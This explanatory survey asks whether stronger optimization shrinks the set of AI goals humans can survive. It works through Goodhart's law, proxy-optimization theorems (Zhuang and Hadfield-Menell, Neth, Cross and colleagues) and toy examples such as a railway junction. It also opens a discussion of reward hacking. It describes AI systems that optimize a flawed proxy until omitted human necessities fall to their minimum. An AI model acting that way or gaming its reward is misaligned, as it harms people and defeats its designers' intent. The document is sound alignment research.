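# Does stronger optimization leave fewer AI goals that humans could survive?

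## What does it mean for a goal to leave room for humans, and to be optimized more strongly?

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend. Designers may get a goal slightly wrong, and a common worry in the field is that an error that does little damage in a weak system could do great damage in a powerful one, up to human extinction. If so, the range of goals that humans could survive may narrow as AI systems become more capable. Whether it does, and how far, depends on what counts as a goal and on what it means to pursue one more strongly.

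### Goals and proxies

In this literature, a goal is a ranking of the possible states of the world from worst to best, usually made by assigning each state a number. A system pursues the goal when its actions make higher-ranked states more likely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) uses two such rankings, a function f for the value humans place on each state and a function g for the value the AI system places on it.

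A proxy is a goal that resembles the intended one but differs from it. People constantly rely on proxies because what they care about is hard to measure. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives the examples of test scores for education, step counts for health, GDP for welfare and citation counts for good research. For an AI, the proxy is whatever goal the system ends up with after training. Cross and colleagues suppose that the designers can check this goal, g, against the intended goal, f, to some standard, and they call any g that passes the check a proxy for f.

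Their simplest example is a railway junction where two trains approach and an AI system controls two switches. Humans would like both trains to go straight on (value 0.9). They mind somewhat if the second train has to turn (0.7) and more if the first one does (0.4), and if both turn, the trains crash (0.0). The system's ranking matches the human one in three of the four cases but gives the crash a value of 1.0.

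### Measuring how strongly a system optimizes

Optimization power is how strongly an agent can steer the world toward outcomes its goal ranks highly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed counting it in bits. The calculation starts with the fraction of possible outcomes that the goal ranks at least as high as the one the agent achieved. This fraction is the chance that a random pick would have done as well, and the base-two logarithm of its reciprocal is the number of bits. If an agent finds the best of 1,024 options, the chance is one in 1,024, which gives 10 bits because 1,024 is 2^10. If it finds the 16th best, the chance is one in 64, which gives 6 bits. Each further bit halves the chance that a random pick would do as well.

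Using this measure requires knowing how the agent ranks outcomes and having some way to count them, and Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate it exactly for most real problems. It also considers only results. One reader of the post complained that it ignored the number of trials, so a lucky guess and a long search would get the same score for the same result.

Machine-learning researchers more often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between a system's behaviour before and after optimization. QuantEcon's lecture *Statistical Divergence Measures* explains KL divergence as the information that a single draw provides for telling two probability distributions apart. Here, it measures how strongly, on average, a single action by the optimized system indicates that it came from that system and not from the original. If p(x) is the probability of action x before optimization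 and q(x) the probability after, the KL divergence is the sum over all actions of q(x) · log[q(x)/p(x)], which is zero when nothing has changed.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the example of a system that produces one of two answers with equal probability, where one answer is better. The optimizer draws several answers and keeps the best. With two draws, it returns the worse answer only when both draws produce it, which happens a quarter of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.19 bits. As the number of draws increases, the probability of returning the better answer approaches 1 and the divergence approaches 1 bit, which it can't exceed because there are only two equally likely answers to choose between.

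The two measures agree in simple cases. A system that starts with 1,024 equally likely options and ends up always choosing the top one scores 10 bits on both. Keeping the best of 1,024 random draws differs slightly, because luck still affects which good options are drawn. Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL divergence of this procedure is at most about 8.6 bits.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used KL divergence to measure optimization in experiments on language models, but warned against using it to compare different optimization methods. Behaviour can change in ways that raise the divergence without advancing the goal, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little divergence. KL divergence is also a limited guide to survival because it measures changes in behaviour, while survival depends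 on the state of the world, which a single rare action might transform.

Theorists often avoid these problems by treating power as an abstract parameter, which Cross and colleagues call k. At k = 0, the system leaves the probabilities of world states unchanged. As k rises, the expected value of the outcome according to g never falls, and as k goes to infinity, nearly all the probability ends up on states close to the top of g's ranking. One optimizer that fits this description, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales so that the total is one. Beirami and colleagues give the same expression for the ideal result of training a language model to earn reward with a penalty on its KL divergence from the original model, where k is one divided by the weight of the penalty.

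Applied to the railway junction, with all four switch settings equally likely at the start, the formula gives these probabilities for the flawed goal:

| Outcome | Human value | System's value | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 23% | 4% |
| First train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 17% | 0.2% |
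| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 31% | 70% |

Under the flawed goal, the chance of a crash is above 99% at k = 50. With the human ranking instead, k = 10 would reduce it to about one in 9,000. Going from k = 0 to k = 10 under the flawed goal takes slightly less than one bit of KL divergence, so a very small world needs little optimization before the goal's error dominates the outcome.

### Goodhart's law

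This kind of failure is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four types. It builds on Garrabrant's earlier *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which illustrates the types using height as a proxy for basketball ability.

- In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for whatever noise is in it, so the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
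- In extremal Goodhart, very high values of the proxy occur in unusual circumstances where the old relationship no longer holds: Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal Goodhart happens when someone forces the proxy up by a route that does not affect the goal, or the other way about, like a person who takes up basketball in order to grow.
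- Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents who exploit the choice of proxy for their own ends, as when aspiring players lie about their height.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes this grouping, arguing that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional one does not seem to be what the original law was about. The extremal type matters most for the survival question because it gives the clearest reason to expect a proxy that works at low power to fail at high power.

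The human taste for sugar is an everyday example. In the environment where humans evolved, sugar was scarce and sweet foods tended to be nutritious, so the taste served people well. Modern people have the same taste but are far more able to satisfy it, and their health is worse as a result.

Manheim and Garrabrant identify two ways this can happen. The proxy may rest on too simple a model, such as a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. The curve is too slight to notice in the range people have observed, but selection moves the system to where the curve dominates. Or the proxy may be exactly right under ordinary conditions, but the relationship changes beyond some boundary. For example, a wind gauge pushed past its design limits may read too low, making it a poor guide to wind damage.

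More selection can make the result worse, not just bring smaller gains. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a geometrical example. Suppose the proxy U and the true goal V are correlated, both average zero, and only combinations inside a large circle around zero are physically possible. Someone who samples a few points and keeps the one with the highest U will tend to get a high V too. With enough samples, though, the chosen point lies close to where U is largest on the circle, and V is near zero there, because the boundary now determines the result rather than the correlation. Regressional Goodhart alone does not have this effect. When simple noise is the only problem, the option with the highest proxy value turns out worse than that value suggests, but it is still the best choice available.

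Yudkowsky calls the AI version of the problem Goodhart's Curse. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* explains that a system optimizing a proxy U in place of people's true values V will in effect search out the places where U overestimates V. The page illustrates part of this with ten possible actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the estimates for them are off by about $2. The other five would each lose $20, but the estimates for them are off by about $100. An agent that takes the action with the highest estimate will usually pick one of the bad five, because they have the biggest overestimates. The curse should get worse as agents become more powerful, according to the page, because they search more options. The page also notes that nobody had yet set out the exact conditions under which the curse applies.

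In the circle example, V falls back only to its average. An argument that humans would die out once a proxy stops tracking their interests therefore needs a further premise, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that optimizers often push variables left out of the goal to extreme values.

### The survivable region

Call a goal tolerant, at a given level of power, if humans stay alive when an AI pursues it with that much power. That is a low bar, which a goal can clear while leaving people miserable or powerless. The survivable region S(k) is the set of all goals that are tolerant at power k. Since an optimizer in the sense of Cross and colleagues produces probabilities and not certainties, the definition needs a threshold:

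S(k) = all goals g for which humans survive with probability at least 1 − ε when an AI pursues g with power k,

where ε is the largest risk one is prepared to call survival. If the railway crash stood for extinction and ε were one half, the flawed goal would belong to S(1) and not to S(10).

The claim to test is that S(k) shrinks as k grows. Part of it is nearly trivial. At k = 0 the goal has no effect, so S(0) contains every goal, provided humans would have survived anyway. If even one goal becomes deadly at some higher k, S(k) is smaller than S(0) there. People disagree about how large S(k) still is at levels of power that AI systems might actually reach. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) states, without endorsing it, the strong hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to human extinction. Variants of that hypothesis differ over whether each goal has its own fatal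 level of power or one level is fatal for nearly all of them.

A goal may also enter the region as k rises. For example, an AI whose goal includes human survival may be too weak to deflect an asteroid at one level of power but able to do so at a higher one. The claim therefore has to be about the size of S(k), which is awkward to define for an infinite set of goals. Ideally, one would weight each goal by how likely training is to produce it. Cross and colleagues consider a weighting that favours simple functions, but point out that it settles little without further assumptions, because the weight of any given function depends on which universal computer one uses to define simplicity. A suitable choice can make that weight as large or as small as one likes.

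The claim about S(k) concerns human survival, so it differs from an older thesis in Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009), which holds that a future not shaped by a detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals will contain almost nothing of worth. Yudkowsky imagines a mind with nearly all human values but no equivalent of boredom, which might spend the rest of time replaying one highly optimized experience. Yudkowsky considers that future nearly worthless, but the description doesn't rule out living humans, who might be the ones having the experience. A future could also be good on this view after humans are gone, since Yudkowsky doesn't object to a galaxy full of strange beings unlike us.

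So value could be fragile while S(k) remained large, for instance if most powerful AIs kept humanity alive in some dull and diminished form. The distinction also affects how to read the mathematics of Cross and colleagues, who call a goal catastrophic if strongly optimizing it drives the expected value of f to its minimum. If people rank some fates below extinction, as they might well do, that minimum is a world with humans still in it.

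Optimization power is also separate from resource appetite, which is how much a goal still gains from further matter, energy or time once it already has a great deal. Suppose two AIs are equally powerful, but one aims to find the factors of a particular large number and the other to make as many paperclips as possible. The factoring goal is satiable, meaning that it gains nothing from resources beyond some amount, while the paperclip goal always gains from another ton of metal. Power determines how reliably an AI achieves the outcomes it ranks highest, and appetite depends on how many resources those outcomes require. Steering the world can take very few resources. Yudkowsky imagines a single switch that decides whether the world is saved or destroyed; setting it correctly takes one bit of optimization and might produce no more than a photon of waste heat.

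An AI's goals may also change over time, either at random or in a consistent direction, which is called goal drift. If S(k) is large, a goal can change a lot and still be one that humans survive, but if S(k) is small, even a slight change may move the goal outside S(k).

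## Why would stronger optimization push what a goal leaves out to extremes?

The best-known statement of this idea comes from Stuart Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). Russell wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that if people care about one of those variables, they may find the result highly undesirable. He compared this to King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that his food did too.

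The word "often" matters because leaving a variable out of a goal doesn't by itself push it in any direction. Suppose an AI can set x and y to anything between 0 and 4, and its goal is to make x as large as possible. It sets x to 4, and y could end up anywhere in that range. Now suppose x and y draw on the same supply, so their total can't exceed 4. The AI can then reach x = 4 only by setting y to 0. Its goal doesn't penalize y, but every unit of y uses up supply that could have gone to x.

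*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports Russell's remark with the fundamental theorem of linear programming. It describes the extreme outcome as certain when the goal is linear and the region of possible states has flat sides and corners. This slightly overstates the theorem, which guarantees only that if there is a best point, at least one corner is as good as any other point. When x and y have separate limits, every point between (4, 0) and (4, 4) is equally good, and y is at an extreme only at the two ends. The case for Russell's remark depends more on shared resources than on geometry.

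Whether what a goal leaves out gets pushed to extremes also depends on how much the goal demands. According to *dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, the remark is probably right when optimization pushes the variables in the goal to unusual values, but not obviously right when they only need to reach plausible ones. If the goal of the AI with the shared supply were to make x exactly 2, it could do so with any y from 0 to 2.

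### A model of shared resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) turns the argument about shared resources into a general model. It describes the world as a list of numerical features, and people want more of each one. Every feature has a minimum value. A cost function C assigns a number to each state of the world, and a state is possible only if that number is zero or less. Because C increases whenever any feature increases, people can't have unlimited amounts of everything.

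True value rises with every feature. The AI's proxy refers to only some of the features and rises with each of those. The rest are the unmentioned features. Starting from the present, the AI moves the world through a series of possible states until its proxy score is as high as it can get, or keeps raising the score forever if there is no maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing else about the AI, so their main results hold however it searches or plans.

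One example is a system that recommends content to users. The designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, which the model represents by requiring the squares of the four numbers to add up to no more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize revenue plus engagement quality. As the system optimizes, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls quickly. The same happens for every other pair of features the designers could choose.

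The best possible state has all four features at 5, for a total of 20. If no feature can go below zero, the system instead ends up with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a total of about 14.1.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this pattern is general: if the world settles into a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound there. To see why, suppose one of these features were still above its lower bound. The AI could reduce it slightly, freeing resources to increase some feature in the proxy. The reduction wouldn't affect the proxy score and the increase would raise it, so the state wasn't the best available. They note that this result is unsurprising and that the final state may not even be bad.

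A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published it, objected that the assumptions about everything strictly increasing were "doing a lot of work". The reviewer's rough restatement of the theorem was that if going in some direction always opens up gains elsewhere, an optimal agent will go as far as it can in that direction.

Two of these assumptions matter a great deal for human survival. The first is that the proxy always rises with more of the features it refers to, so the theorem doesn't cover satiable goals, for which extra resources eventually stop helping. The second is that reducing an unmentioned feature always frees up something the AI can use. This is false for an AI that depends on human workers to run its power stations and chip factories, since letting their health decline would leave it with fewer resources. The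 assumption becomes more plausible once an AI can do without people, which is one way a goal could be tolerant at low power but not at high power.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that works without assuming that everything people care about requires the AI to give something up. The model divides the universe into regions and includes an agent that is indifferent to one of them, such as the region where humans live, so nothing that happens there directly changes the agent's score. Some writers had suggested that a powerful AI would leave such a region alone, for instance because resources are so abundant elsewhere.

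In this model, though, the agent can collect resources in one region and use them in another. Some projects return all the resources they use, as solar panels eventually generate the energy it took to make them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that adding such a project in the neglected region never lowers the agent's score, provided the project uses only resources the agent was leaving idle. If the resources gained allow a better plan elsewhere, the agent has a reason to carry out the project. The agent's indifference to a region therefore protects it only when the region contains nothing worth collecting.

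### When the loss has no limit

Unmentioned features can reach their lower bounds without people losing much, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also asked when the loss would be unlimited. Their condition, which ignores the lower bounds for now, is that for every level of true value u, the states that the cost function allows and that are worth at least u form a compact set. A set of states is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't extend to infinity in any direction. Loosely, the condition means that if you change the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than u.

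When the condition holds and some unmentioned feature can fall far enough, optimizing any proxy that leaves something out eventually brings true value down to or below any level u, however low. The proof takes the states worth at least u and picks the one with the highest proxy score, which compactness guarantees exists. The AI can then reduce an unmentioned feature and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy counts. The new state scores higher than any state worth at least u, so once the AI's score passes the old maximum, the world must be worth less than u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved the converse, that without compactness there is always some proxy that an AI can optimize as far as possible while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

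Diminishing returns are the most natural reason for the condition to hold. If each further unit of resources put into a feature adds less value than the one before, with the gain shrinking towards zero, then moving resources from a feature that has little to one that has plenty becomes a worse and worse trade. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this is enough if value and resource use are both sums of separate contributions from each feature, and if the resources needed for each further unit of a feature never fall towards zero.

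The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example, without diminishing returns, in which pushing an omitted feature to its extreme does no harm. Two features x and y can add up to at most 5, true value is x + 2y, and the AI maximizes y. Each unit of x that the AI gives up allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much to people. The AI drives x to its lower bound, as the theorem requires, and people end up as well off as they can be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the more general point that whether a proxy becomes harmful under optimization depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

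### A two-feature example

Neth also gives a small example in which proxy optimization does cause harm. People care about two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty, and true value is their sum. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the previous one. True value is highest, at 6.64, when resources are divided evenly and x and y are both about 3.32, but the AI maximizes only x.

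Suppose the world starts at (3, 3), with some resources still unused. One path the AI might take is to use up the spare resources first and then take from y:

| Stage | x (the AI's score) | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| y reduced to 2 | 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| y reduced to 1 | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| y reduced to 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

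People do better at first because the AI puts idle resources to use. After that, they lose more with each step, while the AI gains less. Reducing y from 3 to 2 adds 0.42 to x, but reducing it from 1 to 0 adds only 0.08.

If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the same AI makes people better off, raising true value from 4 to 4.25. The final state is the same in both cases, so whether the AI has done harm depends on how good things were before.

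The example can also serve as a toy model of survival. Suppose that humans need y to be at least 1 to stay alive. An AI that kept them alive could raise x to at most 4.17, while one that didn't could reach 4.25. Keeping humans alive would therefore lower the AI's score by about 1.8%. An AI that maximizes only x will still let them die, because its goal gives y no weight and letting them die allows a slightly higher x.

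With a budget of 2,000 instead of 20, keeping y at 1 would lower the score by less than 0.01%, but an AI that maximized x would still take y to zero. So even a powerful AI that could spare humanity with little loss to its goal would need some reason to do so.

The 1.8% figure depends on the shape of the cost function, so it can't be used to estimate the real loss. If the limit were x + y ≤ 5, keeping y at 1 would lower the AI's best score from 5 to 4, a loss of 20%.

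### Neth's conditions

Neth finds compactness unsatisfactory as an explanation of why optimizing a proxy does harm. One reason is that a lower bound can prevent a net loss. The two-feature example satisfies compactness, but people who start at (2, 2) end up better off because y can't fall below zero, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved only that the loss would be great if some lower bound were low enough.

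The other problem is that the compactness condition excludes any measure of value that is bounded below, meaning there is a limit to how bad things can get. If every state is worth at least some minimum, the condition requires the set of all states that the cost function allows to be compact. That set is never compact, because reducing a feature always lowers the cost, so the set extends forever in that direction.

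Neth shows how odd this is by squeezing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped curve. Compactness then no longer holds, even though the ranking of states stays the same, the AI behaves the same way, and people who started at (3, 3) still end up worse off.

This second objection is particularly important for the survival question. If the only thing that counts is whether humans are alive, the value can't fall below zero, so the theorem about unlimited loss doesn't apply and its "arbitrarily bad" result is not a proof of extinction.

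Neth proposes two other conditions. One, Minimal Balance, holds if, in every state that is best for people, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound. Optimizing the proxy takes all the unmentioned features to their lower bounds, so it can't lead to a best state. In the two-feature example, Minimal Balance holds wherever the world starts, and people end up about 2.4 short of the best they could have had.

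Actual Balance is a stronger condition. It holds if some feature the proxy leaves out is currently above its lower bound and every possible state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the present one. Optimizing the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they are now. The condition holds at (3, 3), where true value is 6 and no state with y = 0 is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2).

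Neth considers Actual Balance plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded. In one example, a university department judges its research by the number of publications. A small drop in the significance of each paper might be acceptable if the department published many more, but if significance fell to its minimum, no number of papers would make up for it. Both conditions need little precision about value. Minimal Balance requires only that some states be best, and Actual Balance requires only that people can rank states as better or worse.

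We can apply Actual Balance directly to survival. Neth notes that the theorem about lower bounds requires the proxy to rise with the features it refers to, but doesn't require true value to do so. We can therefore set true value to 1 if humans are alive and 0 if they aren't. Actual Balance then becomes the factual claim that humans are alive now and that there is some feature the proxy doesn't mention whose lower bound would be fatal to them, whatever else the world contained. Breathable oxygen is an obvious candidate, since no amount of anything else can compensate for its absence. This makes the case for extinction simpler than the case for unlimited loss, at least for goals that leave out a necessity. Proxies that mention every feature but weigh them wrongly, which Cross and colleagues also model, need a separate analysis.

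### The lower bound for human life

How much harm this does depends on where the lower bounds are, which the model takes as given. In content recommendation, the lower bound on diversity might be a feed of near-identical videos, which is unpleasant but harmless to most people. The physical lower bounds on the conditions for human life are much more dangerous, because Earth's oxygen, liquid water and farmland could all in principle fall to zero, and humans would die out well before that. Humans also need all of these conditions at once, so a goal that protected the water supply but left out the air would not save them.

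Some necessities don't fit the model well. People need temperatures within a certain range, so more heat isn't always better. One could define the feature as closeness to a comfortable temperature, but then it is unclear whether moving away from that temperature would free any resources. It might if the AI ran heavy industry on Earth and had to use resources to remove the waste heat. If its industry were far out in space, keeping the Earth comfortable might take almost no resources.

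A given AI may also be unable to push a feature anywhere near the lowest level that physics allows. Today nobody could strip the atmosphere of oxygen, and people would resist an AI that tried. Neth considers whether a lack of control could stop an optimizer from driving every unmentioned feature to its minimum, but he thinks it would be unwise to count on this.

If the lower bound is the lowest level the AI can actually reach, greater optimization power would lower it. In the two-feature example, an AI that could push y down only to 1 would finish with a score of 4.17 and leave humans alive. The same goal would kill them once the AI could push y further. This seems to be the most direct way to get a shrinking survivable region from the model, but it adds an assumption. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have no separate parameter for power and assume that the AI succeeds in optimizing its proxy.

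### Why the theorem covers only the long run

That assumption is also why the theorem gives no rate at which unmentioned features decline. It describes only the state that the AI approaches as its score approaches the maximum. The theorem therefore concerns the survivable region S(k) as k goes to infinity, and it leaves open whether any real AI would get close enough to that limit for the result to matter. Neth acknowledges this limitation, quoting the economist John Maynard Keynes's line that "in the long run we are all dead", and adds that results about the short run would need stronger assumptions about how the optimizer moves.

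In the two-feature example, the AI starts at (3, 3) and can raise x to about 4.25. Limited resources force y below 1 only when x passes 4.17, which is about 94% of the possible gain. Up to that point, the AI could always reach the same score in a state where humans survive. The theorem also holds if the cost is linear, with x + y ≤ 6, but then the AI would have to push y below 1 after only two-thirds of the possible gain.

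The theorem also doesn't guarantee that humans would last even that long. It would still hold if an AI first cut y to zero for no benefit and then raised x. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude such behaviour by introducing an "efficient" AI, which never changes a feature more than its gain in score requires. In the example, an efficient AI would leave y at 3 until the spare resources ran out, then reduce it only as far as each increase in x required.

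People would have some warning with an AI like that, since true value would fall back to its starting level when y reached 2, well before anyone died. They could in principle stop the AI at that point, which is the idea behind what Neth calls chill optimization. But they would have to notice the decline in time, and Neth points out that the effects of optimizing a proxy might be delayed.

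## Has it been proved that a slightly wrong goal becomes fatal if optimized hard enough?

Researchers have proved only that, for several ways of checking an AI's goal against human values, some goal would pass the check and still lead to disaster if an AI pursued it with unlimited power. They have not proved that such goals are common, or that a real AI could become powerful enough for one to lead to disaster.

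Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that optimizing an incomplete goal drives whatever the goal omits to a lower bound. Cross and colleagues, whose results address the question most directly, studied goals that may omit nothing but still contain some error.

### What makes a goal catastrophic

The railway example used the Boltzmann optimizer, which multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k·g(x)), where g is the AI's goal, and rescales the results. Cross and colleagues define optimizers more broadly, and their definition also includes an agent that jumps straight to its top-ranked state at any power above zero. The definition fixes only the starting point, the direction and the limit of optimization, so the theorems don't show how much power is dangerous.

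They call a goal η-catastrophic (η is the Greek letter eta) if expected human value ends up at or below η as k goes to infinity, for every optimizer and every initial distribution that gives each state some chance. If η is the lowest value that humans assign to any state, they call the goal catastrophic.

The flawed goal at the railway junction is catastrophic in this sense. It matches the human ranking except that it puts the crash on top. The table shows the expected human value when a Boltzmann optimizer pursues this goal. In the middle column, all four switch settings start equally likely. In the right-hand column, the crash starts with a probability of one in a million, and the other three settings share the rest equally.

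| Power k | Crash as likely as the rest at first | Crash one in a million at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| 150 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

If every setting starts out equally likely, going from k = 0 to k = 1 does almost no harm, but by k = 50 nearly all the value is gone. If the crash starts out rare, the same goal produces good results for much longer. Expected value climbs to 0.90, the most the junction can reach, and someone who tested the system at k = 50 would find nothing wrong. But the AI values the crash 0.1 more than the next-best setting, so each unit of k multiplies the odds of a crash against that setting by e^0.1, or about 1.1. This compounds as k grows, so the crash eventually becomes the likelier of the two, however rare it was at the start.

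The values of k don't correspond to the power of any actual system. Doubling every number in the AI's ranking has the same effect as doubling k, so the scale is arbitrary.

### Finite worlds

Cross and colleagues start with a world that has N possible states. The AI's ranking and the human one each give every state a value between 0 and 1. The designers' test requires that, for a state picked at random, the chance that the two values differ is no more than β.

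Suppose humans don't value all states equally and give none of them a perfect 1. Then a catastrophic goal can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1/N, so only a test that allows no errors excludes every catastrophic goal. To build a catastrophic goal that passes any weaker test, take the human ranking and change the value of the worst state to 1. At the junction, a test that allows one disagreement in four is too weak. With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, and allowing a disagreement on just one of them still lets a catastrophic goal pass.

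The result is less bleak if humans do consider some states perfect. If there are m such states, and humans assign at least three different values overall, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/N. With 100 perfect states out of 1,000, a catastrophic goal would have to differ from the human ranking on at least 101 states, or 10.1% of the total. For the goal to be catastrophic, the AI must rank every perfect state below its own favourite. If even one perfect state tied for first place, some optimizer could settle there and people would be fine.

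That reassurance depends partly on how strict the definition is. Suppose that humans and the AI both rate the setting in which the trains go straight at 1.0, and the AI also rates the crash at 1.0. The goal no longer counts as catastrophic, because an optimizer might choose the straight setting. But a Boltzmann optimizer that starts with every setting equally likely would approach a 50% chance of a crash as it optimized harder.

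If only survival counts in the finite model, every state in which humans are alive has a value of 1 and every other state has a value of 0. All the survivable states then have the maximum value, so a catastrophic goal has to be more than slightly wrong. It has to misvalue every survivable state, as well as at least one state in which humans are dead.

A goal with just one error might give the top score to a million survivable states and one fatal state. Starting with equal probability on every state, a Boltzmann optimizer would never push the chance of extinction above about one in a million, however large k became. So a goal can contain a fatal mistake and remain tolerant at every level of power, provided that a great many survivable states tie for the top score. Most useful goals do rank survivable states against each other, though, and then a single fatal state ranked above them all is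 enough to make the goal deadly.

### Continuous worlds

In a second model, n numbers between 0 and 1 describe the world, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both rankings must be continuous, so that small changes in the world make small changes in value, and each must reach 0 somewhere and 1 somewhere. The test now allows some disagreement, but when the designers draw a state at random, the chance that the two values differ by more than α must be less than β.

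Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic goal can always pass, whatever humans value and however small α and β are. Their proof builds one as follows:

1. Copy the human ranking, but trim its highest and lowest values slightly, by no more than half of α.
2. Choose a state b that humans value at 0, and add a cone-shaped spike that rises to 1 at b.
3. Add a matching dip to 0 somewhere else, so that the goal still uses the whole scale.
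4. Make the spike and the dip so small that a random draw lands in one of them with a probability below β.

The goal differs noticeably from the human ranking only inside the spike and the dip, so it passes. But b is now the only state with a value of 1, and unlimited optimization leads there.

In one dimension the spike has to be thin. If β is 1% and the designers draw states evenly, the spike and the dip must together cover less than a hundredth of the line. In many dimensions the spike can be much wider and still go unnoticed, because a ball takes up very little of the volume of the box around it. In ten dimensions, a ball half as wide as the world fills only about 2.4 millionths of it.

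Testing the goal at the state that is worst for humans doesn't help much, because the goal could still peak right beside that state, and optimizing it could then bring human value arbitrarily close to its minimum. A guarantee that the goal and human value never differ by more than α at any state would work, because human value at the state the goal ranks highest would then be within 2α of its maximum. Testing a sample of states can't provide that guarantee, since the goal may spike between them.

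The theorem is about human value reaching its minimum, which needn't mean extinction. Extinction follows only if it is the worst outcome and every world where humans survive is better by some margin. For instance, if extinction is worth 0 and any world where humans survive is worth at least 0.1, an expected value of 0.01 means the chance of survival is at most 10%.

However, the construction is easy to adapt. If the spike is at a state where everyone is dead, and would still be dead after small changes to that state, the goal still passes the test and strong optimization still leads to extinction. The spike could just as easily be at the best possible state, in which case the goal would pass the test and strong optimization would make the world perfect. The method proves that both kinds of goal exist, but gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

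### The right attributes at the wrong rates

Neth pointed out that an incomplete goal is only one kind of proxy. A goal might include everything people care about but combine it too simply, such as by a plain sum when the true value is a weighted sum. Cross and colleagues analyse such goals, which they call tradeoff proxies. The AI's score rises with every attribute that people value, but the AI may trade one attribute for another at a rate people would reject.

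The result depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of possible combinations of attributes in which none can increase without another decreasing. Provided the attributes can't grow without limit, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. This is because, for any point on the frontier, one can construct a goal that rises with every attribute and peaks only at that point.

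In their example, an AI runs a restaurant on a fixed budget, and its goal counts both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Better ingredients mean fewer meals. At one end of this tradeoff, the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction falls to nothing. Some goals that count both would lead the AI there.

The earlier example with two features, where 2^x + 2^y could not exceed 20 and humans needed y to be at least 1, illustrates how wrong the rates have to be before humans die. Suppose people value x and y equally but the AI maximizes x + c·y, with c less than 1. At the AI's best point, c equals 2^y divided by 2^x, unless y has already reached zero. If c is 1/9, y is exactly 1, and if c is 1/19 or less, y is zero. Humans would therefore survive in this example even if the AI undervalued y by a factor of nine.

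If the limit were x + y ≤ 6 instead, undervaluing y by any amount would reduce y to zero. So the damage from a given error depends heavily on the shape of the frontier, and nobody knows that shape for the real world.

Total catastrophe, where human value falls to its minimum, is harder to produce with these goals. It requires a possible state from which every alternative is better on some attribute and worse on another. For example, if the possible states form a narrow diamond on a graph of two attributes, slanting from top left to bottom right, the corners at those two ends meet this condition. Cross and colleagues consider such shapes possible but not very natural, and say the same of "sturdy" shapes, which rule out even partial catastrophes. Human survival depends on whether the frontier includes a world without humans. If every efficient use of resources kept people safely alive, no goal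 of this type could kill them in the limit.

### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a simplified goal, or proxy, can avoid ever conflicting with the true one in reinforcement learning, where an AI learns to choose actions that earn reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if a change in behaviour that raises the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

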